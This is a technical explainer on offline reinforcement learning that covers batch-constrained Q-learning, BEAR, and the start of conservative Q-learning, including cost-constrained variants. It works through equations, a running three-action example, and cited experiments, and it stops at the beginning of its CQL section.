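# Batch-constrained and conservative Q-learning, and their use under safety constraints

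## What does learning from a fixed dataset involve, and what does a cost limit add?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision policy from a fixed dataset of recorded experience, with no new trials. Older papers call this "batch" reinforcement learning. The records may come from human drivers, hospital charts or an older control program, and the goal is a policy that performs better than the one that produced them. A better policy must sometimes choose differently from the records, which hold little or no evidence about those choices. Standard methods tend to assign unduly high values to actions that nobody has tried, and then choose them.

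Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) and conservative Q-learning (CQL) are two remedies. BCQ limits the policy to actions that resemble those in the data, while CQL lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. Both were designed to consider only reward. Where a wrong action can injure someone or wreck a machine, designers often add a second quantity, cost, and require the policy to keep it below a limit. The program must then estimate cost from the same incomplete records.

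### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the system is in a state $s$, the policy picks an action $a$, a numerical reward $r(s,a)$ follows, and the system moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used tutorial, write the objective as

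$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory (one run of states and actions), and $H$ is its length, which may be infinite. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives one step later counts as 9.

The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that total into the immediate reward and the value of whatever comes next:

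$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big].$$

A learning program computes the right-hand side from its current estimate of $Q$, moves $Q(s,a)$ towards this target, and repeats. Each update is called a Bellman backup. With an exact table of values and known transition probabilities, repeated backups converge on the true $Q^{\pi}$. Practical programs use a neural network and sampled transitions instead.

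Q-learning aims at the best policy directly. Its target takes the highest-valued next action:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, finding that maximum exactly is generally impractical. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to propose actions, and call the Q-network the critic. Training alternates between two steps. The critic step minimises $\big(Q(s,a)-[r+\gamma Q(s',a')]\big)^2$ over the data, with $a'$ drawn from the actor. The actor step adjusts the actor's policy $\pi$ to raise $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]$, so the actor learns to propose actions that approximately maximise $Q$.

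### Learning from records alone

In online reinforcement learning, the current policy acts, its results join the dataset, and the next round of training uses them. Offline training removes the first two steps. The program learns only from a fixed set of transitions $\mathcal{D}=\{(s,a,r,s')\}$ produced by some behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, which is often unknown and may be a mixture of many people's habits.

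Researchers usually accept the limits of a fixed dataset because trial and error would be dangerous. No hospital, for example, would let a half-trained program experiment on patients. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, applied CQL to the records of 3,070 intensive-care patients to learn when to give steroids, and how much. Each state consists of 17 clinical variables, such as heart rate and blood urea nitrogen, for one 24-hour period. The action is one of ten dose levels, from none to more than 400 mg of hydrocortisone or its equivalent. The reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death, and the discount factor is 0.99. The behaviour policy is the one the clinicians followed.

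Driving has the same structure with continuous actions. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, trained CQL on roughly 200,000 recorded traffic scenes of nine seconds each. The state includes the car's own motion, the 15 nearest road users, the lanes and the intended route. Each action consists of a target acceleration and a steering angle. The reward increases with progress along the route and falls when the time to a possible collision is short or the ride is rough.

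One could simply copy the recorded drivers, which is called behavioural cloning. But a small mistake takes the car into a situation the recorded drivers never got into, where the next mistake is more likely. Levine and colleagues cite a bound for this effect. If a copying policy errs at rate $\epsilon$ on the recorded states, its expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps can grow as $H^2\epsilon$. It grows only as $H\epsilon$ if an expert can label the states the policy itself visits. For a nine-second scene at ten steps a second and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two figures are 8.1 and 0.09, ignoring constants.

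A policy trained to copy people's decisions also cannot be expected to do better than they did. Offline reinforcement learning tries to do better by answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the doctor had given 100 mg less. The data contain answers to some of these questions, because another doctor did give less to a similar patient, but not to others. If the records contain no route to a high reward, no training method can be relied on to find one.

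### Why untried actions get the highest values

The trouble enters through the Bellman target. Every next state $s'$ in a target comes from the dataset, so the critic has at least seen that state. The next action $a'$ comes from the policy under training, or from the maximum, and it may be an out-of-distribution action, one that the dataset does not contain, or hardly contains, for that state. The critic then has to supply a value for a pair on which it never trained. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, the paper that introduced BCQ, named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. They traced it to three sources:

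- The data may simply lack the pair $(s',a')$ or anything near it.
- With few samples, the recorded next states may misrepresent the true transition probabilities.
- Training weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data, so the critic can be poor on pairs that the new policy favours.

Suppose state $s$ has three actions, A, B and C, with true long-run rewards of 5, 8 and 2. A makes up 80% of the data at $s$, B makes up 20%, and C never occurs. The critic learns the values of A and B well, but the data don't constrain its estimate for C, which happens to be 12. Suppose also that a recorded action in an earlier state leads to $s$ with reward 0, and that the discount factor is 0.9. The naive target for that earlier action is $0+0.9\times12=10.8$, but the best achievable value is $0.9\times8=7.2$.

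The excess of 3.6 now belongs to an action that the dataset does contain, and the next backup carries it one step further back. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express the build-up as an inequality. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the total error of the estimate after $k$ rounds and $\delta_k(s,a)$ the new error that round $k$ introduces. Then

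$$\zeta_k(s,a)\le\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

Each round multiplies the old error by $\gamma$ and adds a new error, $\delta_k$. If each new error is at most $\delta$, the bound on the total approaches $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ at the sepsis study's discount factor of 0.99. The new error is likely to be large for untried actions, because training never directly reduces the error there.

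Estimates that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low do not cancel out, because the maximum tends to select the ones that are too high. If the critic had output −4 for C instead of 12, the error would in a sense have been just as serious, but the maximum would not have selected C and the target would have been correct. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a general version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. If all $m$ actions in a state are equally good and the estimates are right on average across the actions but not individually, with mean squared error $C$, the largest estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. They also quote an earlier result of Thrun and Schwartz that if errors are spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the target can be too high by $\gamma\epsilon\frac{m-1}{m+1}$ on average. At $\gamma=0.9$, that is $0.45\epsilon$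 for three actions and about $0.74\epsilon$ for ten.

An actor has the same bias as an explicit maximum because it is trained towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. Double Q-learning, the correction that van Hasselt and colleagues developed for deep networks, chooses the action with one set of weights and evaluates it with another. This removes much of the bias when the two sets' errors are independent. But it adds no information about C, so two critics trained without data on C can both overestimate its value.

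Online, the policy would try C and receive 2 instead of 12, and training on that result would lower the estimate until B ranked highest. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can even be useful online, because they lead the policy to explore actions for which it has little data. With a fixed dataset, the policy never tries C, so the critic's estimate can stay at 12 however long training continues. Collecting more data from the same behaviour policy does not help either, because the new records would not include C. Both groups observed failures of this kind in simulated robots.

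How bad the problem gets depends on the data. If the behaviour policy chose actions uniformly at random, the dataset contains every action, and Levine and colleagues note that standard actor-critic methods can then do very well. Medical and driving records, by contrast, are missing certain actions because doctors and drivers have good reason to avoid them.

Checking a finished policy against the records raises related problems, because the check often relies on another learned Q-function. Zhang and colleagues estimated the average return of the clinicians' own decisions at 1.84, but 38.6% of the patients died, which puts the average survival reward at about 0.23. They also tested small daily bonuses for improvement, but these can add at most 0.15 a day over seven days, so the true average could hardly exceed 1.3. A rescaling of the rewards may explain the gap. The clinicians' estimate can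 at least be compared with what happened to their patients, whereas a new policy has no such outcomes to compare with.

### Reward, cost and the limit between them

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward. *DiDrive* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated car. The reward at each step includes the current speed, up to a desired speed, and a collision subtracts 100. Any such penalty sets how much reward offsets one harmful event. Here, ignoring discounting and the other reward terms, ten steps at a speed of 10 offset one collision. The designer finds out only after training whether the policy crashes rarely enough.

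A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) states the requirement directly. It adds to the MDP a cost function $c(s,a)$, which measures harm or rule-breaking at each step, and a cost limit $d$. The task becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

To solve it, programs usually train two critics. *SGPC* (2026), a recent method for safe reinforcement learning, defines them side by side. The reward critic $Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the Q-function from before. The cost critic has the same form with $c$ in place of $r$:

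$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

The cost critic's target is $c+\gamma Q_c(s',a')$, which also contains an action that the dataset may lack. Here the harmful error is underestimation, because training a policy to keep cost down favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates, just as training it to maximize reward favors actions whose reward the critic overestimates.

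Most offline versions of the problem therefore also require the new policy to stay close to the behaviour policy. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) writes this condition as $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\le\epsilon$, where $D$ is some measure of the distance between the two policies. Training then has to increase reward, keep cost within its limit and keep the policy near the data, commonly using an adjustable weight on cost (a Lagrange multiplier) to balance these aims. Zheng and colleagues regard the conflict between them as a main source of unstable training.

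In the three-action example, the true long-run costs of A, B and C are 1, 4 and 9. The cost limit is 3, applied at $s$ to keep the arithmetic simple. The cost critic outputs 0 for the untried C.

| Action in state $s$ | Share of data | True reward | True cost | Reward critic | Cost critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 20% | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 0% | 2 | 9 | 12 | 0 |

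Without a limit, B is the best choice. With the limit, B alone exceeds it, and A is the best single action. A policy that randomises, choosing B two-thirds of the time and A one-third, has an expected reward of 7 at an expected cost of exactly 3, which is the highest expected reward possible within the limit. The behaviour policy earns 5.6 at a cost of 1.6. A program that relies on its critics picks C every time, because they estimate that C has the highest reward and no cost. It then collects a reward of 2 and a cost of 9, three times the limit. The constraint doesn't prevent this because the program checks the estimated cost rather than the actual cost.

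### Limits on the total and limits at every step

A limit on expected total cost suits harms that add up. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, whose energy use before the next charging station must stay within what the battery holds. But the limit applies to an average over many runs, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly that it does not bound the cost of each run. The mixed policy in the example meets its limit of 3 by incurring a cost of 4 on two visits out of three and a cost of 1 on the third. Similarly, a car that meets its energy limit on average could still run out of charge on some trips.

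Discounting weakens the limit further. At a discount factor of 0.99, harm 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of its size. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem with a limit on the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode, so a method that trains a discounted cost critic has to convert between the two scales.

A stricter rule requires the total cost of every run, not just the average, to stay within the limit. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats this version as a separate problem. If the costs in the table are exact for each visit, this rule excludes the mixed policy and leaves only A.

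A stricter kind of limit applies at every step. Zheng and colleagues call this a hard constraint, as opposed to a soft constraint, which limits expected total cost. They use a violation function $h(s)$ that is positive exactly when a state breaks the rule, such as when a robot is inside an obstacle, and require $h(s_t)\le0$ for all $t$. If cost is never negative and is positive whenever a violation occurs, requiring an expected total cost of zero also rules out violations at every step. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates its objective this way. *FISAR* (2020) similarly converts a per-step rule into a limit on total cost by assigning a cost of 1 to each violation and 0 otherwise, and requiring the undiscounted sum to be at most 0.

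A limit of zero is hard to enforce. A learned cost critic rarely outputs exactly zero, even for a safe action, so the test $Q_c=0$ rejects nearly every action. Zheng and colleagues, and later Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) in *Safe Score Matching*, instead estimate the worst single violation along a trajectory, $\max_t h(s_t)$. This value is negative when the policy stays safe, which leaves some margin for error. Some states have no safe policy, such as when a car is already sliding towards a wall. If any positive cost counts as a violation, state $s$ in the example is one of these, since even A has a cost of 1. In such states Zheng and colleagues drop the reward and minimise the violation. They knew of no earlier offline method that had used anything except the soft constraint.

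## How does a batch-constrained policy avoid unseen actions?

BCQ excludes unfamiliar actions from both the critic's target and the final policy. Fujimoto and colleagues supported this strict rule with three experiments in which a standard method failed on data that seemed good enough to learn from.

### Three failures on plausible data

The experiments used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, and tested it mainly on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. In each experiment, one DDPG agent controlled the robot, and its experience became the dataset. A second DDPG agent, starting from random weights, learned from that dataset without ever controlling the robot.

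For the "final buffer" dataset, the first agent trained for a million time steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions, so that the records would cover many states and actions. The second agent then trained on all of these records, but it performed much worse than the first, and its value estimates were highly unstable.

In the "concurrent" experiment, the two agents trained at the same time, with the same algorithm and the same growing dataset. They differed only in their starting weights and in which of them chose the actions. The agent that didn't choose the actions performed much worse in every trial.

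The "imitation" dataset held a million transitions from a fully trained expert, so copying the expert's actions would have done well. The DDPG agent instead soon picked actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute such failures to the three sources of extrapolation error described earlier: absent data, model bias and training mismatch. The experiments don't separate their effects, but model bias (too few samples of a random outcome) probably contributed little because Hopper's physics are deterministic. Absent data is the obvious explanation for the imitation failure, because an expert's records show almost no mistakes. Training mismatch fits the concurrent failure better, because one agent's behavior produced the records and another agent had to learn from them.

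They also tried a less strict remedy, training 4 or 10 critics on the imitation data together with a policy that favoured actions for which the critics' estimates were similar. This stabilised the value estimates, but the policy still departed from the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ.

### The rule for a table of values

When states and actions are few enough to list, BCQ changes one thing in Q-learning. The maximum in the target covers only the actions that the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ contains for the next state:

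$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a':\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{D}}Q(s',a')\Big).$$

The learning rate $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate. In the three-action example, the maximum is now 8, the value of B, instead of 12, the value of the untried action C. This gives the earlier action its correct target of 7.2. The false value of 12 remains in the table, but no update uses it.

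Fujimoto and colleagues give another small example, with states $s_0$ and $s_1$ and actions $a_0$ and $a_1$. Choosing $a_1$ in $s_0$ earns a reward of 1, and every other choice earns nothing. The data contain only the best behaviour, which is to choose $a_1$ in $s_0$, leading to $s_1$, and then $a_0$ in $s_1$, leading back to $s_0$. Kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method, values an action by averaging over similar states where the data include that action. The data have only one record of each action, so this method gives each action the same value in both states. At a discount factor of 0.9, the values are about 5.3 for $a_1$ and 4.7 for $a_0$, so the policy chooses $a_1$ even in $s_1$, where it earns nothing. A batch-constrained policy has to choose $a_0$ in $s_1$, because the data contain no other action there.

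The proof of this rule requires a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also requires a coherent dataset, where every recorded next state, unless it ends the episode, appears in the data with an action taken from it. Complete trajectories meet this second condition, but a recording that breaks off midway does not.

The proof starts by noting that Q-learning on a fixed dataset solves a slightly different decision problem from the real one. There, the transition probabilities are the frequencies in the data, and any state-action pair missing from the data leads to an invented final state, with a reward equal to the pair's initial value in the Q-table. A policy's estimated value is exactly right for every possible reward function only if the frequencies match the true probabilities at every pair the policy visits. In a deterministic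 environment, one record of a pair is enough for a match, so the policy only has to keep to recorded pairs. Coherence guarantees that at least one such policy exists from any recorded starting state.

If the learning rate meets the usual conditions and every record is sampled repeatedly, the constrained update converges to the best policy that uses only the state-action pairs in the data. From any state in the data, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. If the data contained every possible transition, the constraint would exclude no actions, and the update would find the best policy overall, as ordinary Q-learning does.

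The best batch-constrained policy can also earn more than any run in the dataset by joining parts of different runs. Suppose one run earns 1 before reaching a junction and 0 afterwards, while another earns 0 before reaching the same junction and 5 afterwards. The constrained policy can follow the first run to the junction and the second run from there, earning 6 before discounting.

### When outcomes depend on chance

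In a random environment, one record of an action is no longer enough to determine its value. Suppose action D gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so its true value is 1. If the data contain D only once, with a reward of 10, the tabular method values D at 10 and prefers it to B. The constraint doesn't prevent this, because D is in the dataset. The frequencies in the data may need infinitely many samples to match the true probabilities exactly, and until they do, taking the maximum tends to favor actions whose recorded outcomes were lucky.

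In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) tested a version of tabular BCQ that excludes an action if its probability *given the state* is below a threshold. This test ignores how rare the state is. If a state occurs once in a million steps, its single recorded action has a frequency of 100% there and passes any threshold, although the estimate rests on one sample. They built two small decision problems in which this matters, and in 100 runs at each dataset size, the constrained methods often failed to find the best policy. In one of the problems, more data at first made existing methods worse, because rare events began to appear in the records and the methods relied on them. Only very large datasets corrected this.

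Their own method applies the threshold to how often a state and action occur together, and counts the future value of any pair below it as zero, the lowest value possible in their setting. Even in stochastic environments, the method is guaranteed to find a policy close to the best among those that rarely leave the pairs the data covers well.

### Deep BCQ, step by step

When actions are continuous, checking whether an exact action appears in the dataset is no longer useful, because two steering angles almost never match exactly. Deep BCQ instead uses a generative model, a network trained to produce actions that resemble the recorded ones for a given state.

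Fujimoto and colleagues use a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns a recorded state and action into a short random code, and its decoder turns the state and the code back into an action. Training reduces the squared difference between the recorded action and its reconstruction, and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. To generate a new action, BCQ draws a random code and decodes it. Before decoding, it clips each number in the code to between −0.5 and 0.5 to limit how far the output can depart from actions in the data.

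Training repeats these steps on batches of 100 recorded transitions $(s,a,r,s')$:

1. Update the VAE on the recorded states and actions.
2. For each next state $s'$, draw $n=10$ candidate actions from the VAE.
3. Shift each candidate slightly with a perturbation network, which can move each component of the action by at most $\Phi$. Call the results $\tilde a_1,\dots,\tilde a_n$.
4. Score each candidate with two critics, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and compute the target
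$$y=r+\gamma\max_i\Big[\lambda\min_{j=1,2}Q_j(s',\tilde a_i)+(1-\lambda)\max_{j=1,2}Q_j(s',\tilde a_i)\Big].$$
5. Move both critics' estimates for the recorded pair $(s,a)$ towards $y$.
6. Adjust the perturbation network so that its shifts raise the value that $Q_1$ assigns.

The targets come from slowly updated copies of the critics and the perturbation network, a common way to stabilize training. To choose an action, the trained policy samples ten candidate actions for the current state, shifts each one with the perturbation network, and takes the one with the highest $Q_1$ value.

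The weight $\lambda$ is 0.75, so the lower of the two scores counts three times as much as the higher. If the critics score one candidate 7 and 8, its combined score is $0.75\times7+0.25\times8=7.25$. Another candidate with scores of 4 and 12 gets $0.75\times4+0.25\times12=6$ and loses, although its average is higher. The critics' scores tend to differ where they have little data, so this rule lowers the value of actions that lead to unfamiliar states. The generative model can't identify those actions, because it accounts only for whether an action is familiar in the current state.

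### Between imitation and Q-learning

Two settings, $n$ and $\Phi$, determine how far BCQ departs from the recorded behaviour. With $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, BCQ draws one plausible action and takes it, which amounts to behavioural cloning. As $n$ grows without limit and $\Phi$ grows to the full range of actions, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning, which searches all actions for the one with the highest value.

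In the three-action example, a perfect generative model would propose A 80% of the time and B 20%. With one candidate, the policy chooses B on 20% of its visits and earns 5.6 on average, as the behaviour policy does. With ten candidates, B is among them about 89% of the time, and the average rises to about 7.7.

A larger $n$ also carries a risk. If the model is slightly wrong and proposes C 1% of the time, C appears among ten candidates on about 10% of visits and among a hundred on about 63%. Whenever C appears, the policy chooses it because the critic's false value of 12 is the highest.

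*EMaQ* (2020), a simplified successor to BCQ, drops the perturbation network, which is unnecessary with a good generative model and enough candidates, and relies only on the number of candidates, $n$. Its target is the average of the highest critic value over random sets of $n$ candidates. At $n=1$ this is the value of the behaviour policy, and it moves towards the Q-learning target as $n$ increases. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) also treats the perturbation network as optional.

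Allowing shifts of up to $\Phi$ reduces the number of samples needed, since ten draws alone can't cover an action with many components. When Fujimoto and colleagues increased $\Phi$ on the imitation data, performance dropped and the value estimates became less stable, as one would expect if larger shifts move actions outside the region the data cover.

### What BCQ achieved

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on the three kinds of dataset where DDPG had failed. They used Hopper and two other simulated robots, with the same settings throughout. BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy in every case. It also beat every other method they tried, except on the expert data, where behavioural cloning did best.

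A fourth test used data that more closely resembles the records of real operators. The dataset held only 100,000 transitions from an expert that chose a random action 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. DDPG and behavioural cloning both did poorly, while BCQ did much better than the noisy demonstrator. Behavioural cloning does not use reward, so it cannot distinguish the expert's choices from the random ones. BCQ can use its critics to rank these actions and choose the better one.

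These results depend on carefully chosen settings. BCQ never failed with those settings, but with slight changes to them it sometimes became unstable on the concurrent task with HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, after 750,000 or more training steps. Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that the VAE had begun to produce actions unlike those in the data. BCQ still performed well in those runs, which they attribute to its partial reliance on imitation.

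### A threshold for discrete actions

If there are only a few possible actions, a network can estimate the probability of each one directly, and BCQ needs neither random candidates nor perturbations. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, allow an action only if its estimated probability $G(a\mid s)$ is large enough relative to that of the most common action:

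$$\frac{G(a\mid s)}{\max_{\hat a}G(\hat a\mid s)}>\tau.$$

The training target and the policy both use the highest-valued action that passes this test. Because the test uses a ratio, it adapts to the state. If ten actions each make up 10% of the data for a state, each has a ratio of 1 and all ten pass.

The default threshold is $\tau=0.3$. In the three-action example, A makes up 80% of the data and B 20%, so A's ratio is 1, B's is $0.2/0.8=0.25$, and C's is 0. B and C both fall below the threshold, so the policy can only choose A. A earns 5, which is less than B's 8 and the behaviour policy's 5.6. The target for the earlier action falls from the correct 7.2 to 4.5. A threshold of 0.2 would keep B and still exclude C.

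At $\tau=0$, every action passes the threshold, because a neural network gives even C a tiny positive probability, so the method becomes ordinary Q-learning. As $\tau$ approaches 1, only the most common action passes, and the method imitates the behavior in the data.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this version, discrete BCQ, on nine Atari games. The data came from a single, partly trained deep Q-network (DQN, a standard Q-learning program for discrete actions), which produced 10 million transitions per game. It chose random actions 20% of the time in most episodes and almost never in the rest. Discrete BCQ beat every other offline method in all nine games, but in most of them it did no better than the same DQN without the random actions. The researchers describe the result as closer to "robust imitation" than to true batch reinforcement learning.

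The settings explain much of that. In a game with four actions, the DQN's preferred action makes up about 88% of the data, and random choices give each of the other three about 4%. The ratio is roughly 0.05, far below the threshold of 0.3. If the probability estimates were accurate, the DQN's preferred action would nearly always be the only one permitted, and no improvement would be possible.

Varied data can make the constraint unnecessary. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) trained a standard DQN offline, with an updated optimiser and no constraint, on the complete learning history of an online DQN. This history contained 50 million transitions per game from a long series of changing policies. The offline DQN scored higher than the fully trained online DQN in 41 of 60 games. The same kind of algorithm did poorly on data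 from a single policy.

### BEAR: which actions, and how often

Kumar and colleagues argue that BCQ is too strict because it makes a policy imitate how often each action occurs in the data. A policy can also stay within the data by choosing only among the actions that occur there, regardless of their frequency. If the behaviour policy acts uniformly at random, matching its frequencies forces the new policy to act randomly too, even when the best action is clear from the data.

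*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these two rules a density constraint and a support constraint. The support of the behaviour policy is the set of actions to which it gives positive probability. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) writes the support constraint as

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=0\;\Rightarrow\;\pi(a\mid s)=0.$$

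In the three-action example, a support constraint excludes C but allows the policy to choose B every time and earn 8. A common density constraint limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A KL limit of 0.5 also excludes C, but the policy can choose B at most about 66% of the time and earns about 7.

It is debatable whether BCQ imposes a density constraint or a support constraint. Kumar and colleagues class it as a density constraint, whereas the 2025 paper lists methods that sample candidates and choose the highest-valued one, as BCQ does, under the support constraint. The answer depends on $n$, the number of candidates. With unlimited candidates, every action in the support is eventually sampled, so only its value affects the choice. With ten, an action that makes up 1% of the data is sampled less than 10% of the time, so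 frequency still matters a good deal.

Kumar and colleagues' own method is bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR). Its theory uses a set of policies $\Pi_\epsilon$ that never choose an action whose probability under the behaviour policy is below $\epsilon$. For any set of permitted policies $\Pi$, they bound how far the result can fall short of the best possible policy. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

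$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta+\frac{\alpha(\Pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the typical new error in each backup. The coefficient $C(\Pi)$ measures how far the permitted policies can take the agent from the states in the data, and $\alpha(\Pi)$ measures how much the restriction reduces the achievable reward. Permitting only the behaviour policy gives $C=1$, the smallest possible value, but usually a large $\alpha$. Permitting more policies lowers $\alpha$ and raises $C$, which can become infinite once those policies leave the support of the data.

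For $\Pi_\epsilon$ the coefficient is finite but can be very large. Its upper bound grows with $1/f(\epsilon)$, where $f(\epsilon)$ is the frequency in the data of the rarest state that a permitted policy can reach. If that frequency is 0.001, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the bound is about 94,000 times the coefficient of the behaviour policy. Liu and colleagues exploited this weakness with their rare states. They also note that when values are stored in a table, BEAR is essentially the same as BCQ with a threshold.

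### How BEAR enforces the constraint

In practice, BEAR trains an ordinary actor and requires its actions to stay close to samples of recorded behaviour. The measure of closeness is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a set $X$ of behaviour samples and a set $Y$ of actor samples, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\bar k(X,X)+\bar k(Y,Y)-2\,\bar k(X,Y),$$

where $\bar k(X,Y)$ is the average similarity between an action in $X$ and an action in $Y$. The similarity score, called a kernel, shrinks as two actions get further apart. The result is small when the actor's samples lie among the behaviour samples. Kumar and colleagues require an average MMD of at most 0.05, and a Lagrange multiplier raises the penalty on the actor whenever it exceeds that.

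With many samples, MMD compares how often actions occur, which makes it a density constraint. BEAR uses only four or five samples, too few to show these frequencies but enough to show roughly where the actions lie. When Kumar and colleagues simulated this with small samples from a bell-shaped distribution, a flat distribution over the same range scored slightly closer to the original than a second sample from the original did. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that the argument rests largely on such empirical evidence, and reports that BEAR became numerically unstable on some narrow datasets.

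Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on simulated robots, using datasets of a million transitions each from a random, a half-trained and a near-optimal policy. On the half-trained policy's data, BEAR beat BCQ by a wide margin, and BCQ's scores often followed those of behavioural cloning. On random data, BCQ did poorly, while unconstrained learning often did well because no action was out of distribution. Both BCQ and BEAR did well on near-optimal data. When Kumar and colleagues replaced BEAR's MMD constraint with a KL limit, performance on the half-trained data usually fell, and on two robots the value estimates tended to diverge.

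The comparison somewhat favours BEAR, because Kumar and colleagues adjusted a few of its settings for individual robots but ran BCQ from its published code. They acknowledge that BEAR's performance sometimes declined in long training runs.

### Dependence on the behaviour model

BCQ and BEAR both need a model of the behaviour policy, and errors in that model can let out-of-distribution actions back in. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that constraints of this kind can fail dramatically when a model with a single peak is fitted to data with several. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a single bell curve peaks in the middle, so the most likely action under the model is to drive straight into the obstacle. BEAR draws its behaviour samples from roughly this kind of model, a bell curve squeezed into the permitted range of actions.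 BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a cost limit to these two methods and so face the same risk.

BCQ's VAE can represent several peaks, but it is not exact. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a VAE may still generate actions outside the dataset, which brings back extrapolation error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (2022) addresses this by focusing on the sampler's accuracy, while still choosing among sampled candidates.

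Other methods, such as *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), or SPOT, estimate the probability of an action and penalise the actor when that probability is too low. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that VAEs estimate these probabilities with considerable error and instead uses a diffusion model, which generates its output by removing noise in stages. The 2025 paper's penalty is zero inside the estimated support and a fixed amount outside it, so a small error near the boundary can switch the whole penalty on or off. SPOT's penalty changes gradually there and is less sensitive to such errors.

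The policy update can also avoid generated actions. InAC, a 2023 method described in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization*, trains the policy only on recorded actions and gives more weight to the better ones. It also divides each weight by the action's estimated frequency, so that actions gain no advantage from being common. In the three-action example, this multiplies B's weight by 5 and A's by 1.25. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses no behaviour model. It adds a single behavioural-cloning term to the actor's objective in TD3, a successor to DDPG. This method matched the best offline methods of its time on a standard set of simulated control tasks.

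## How does conservative Q-learning lower the value of unseen actions?

BCQ and BEAR restrict the actions a policy can choose, but they do not correct the critic's errors, such as the false value of 12 for the untried action C. CQL instead trains the critic to give low values to actions that the data do not support. Because it does not constrain the policy, it needs no model of the behaviour policy.

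*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) develops the method in three steps. It starts with a penalty that lowers values, adds a term that raises the values of recorded actions, and then directs the penalty at whichever actions the critic currently rates highest.

### Pushing values down

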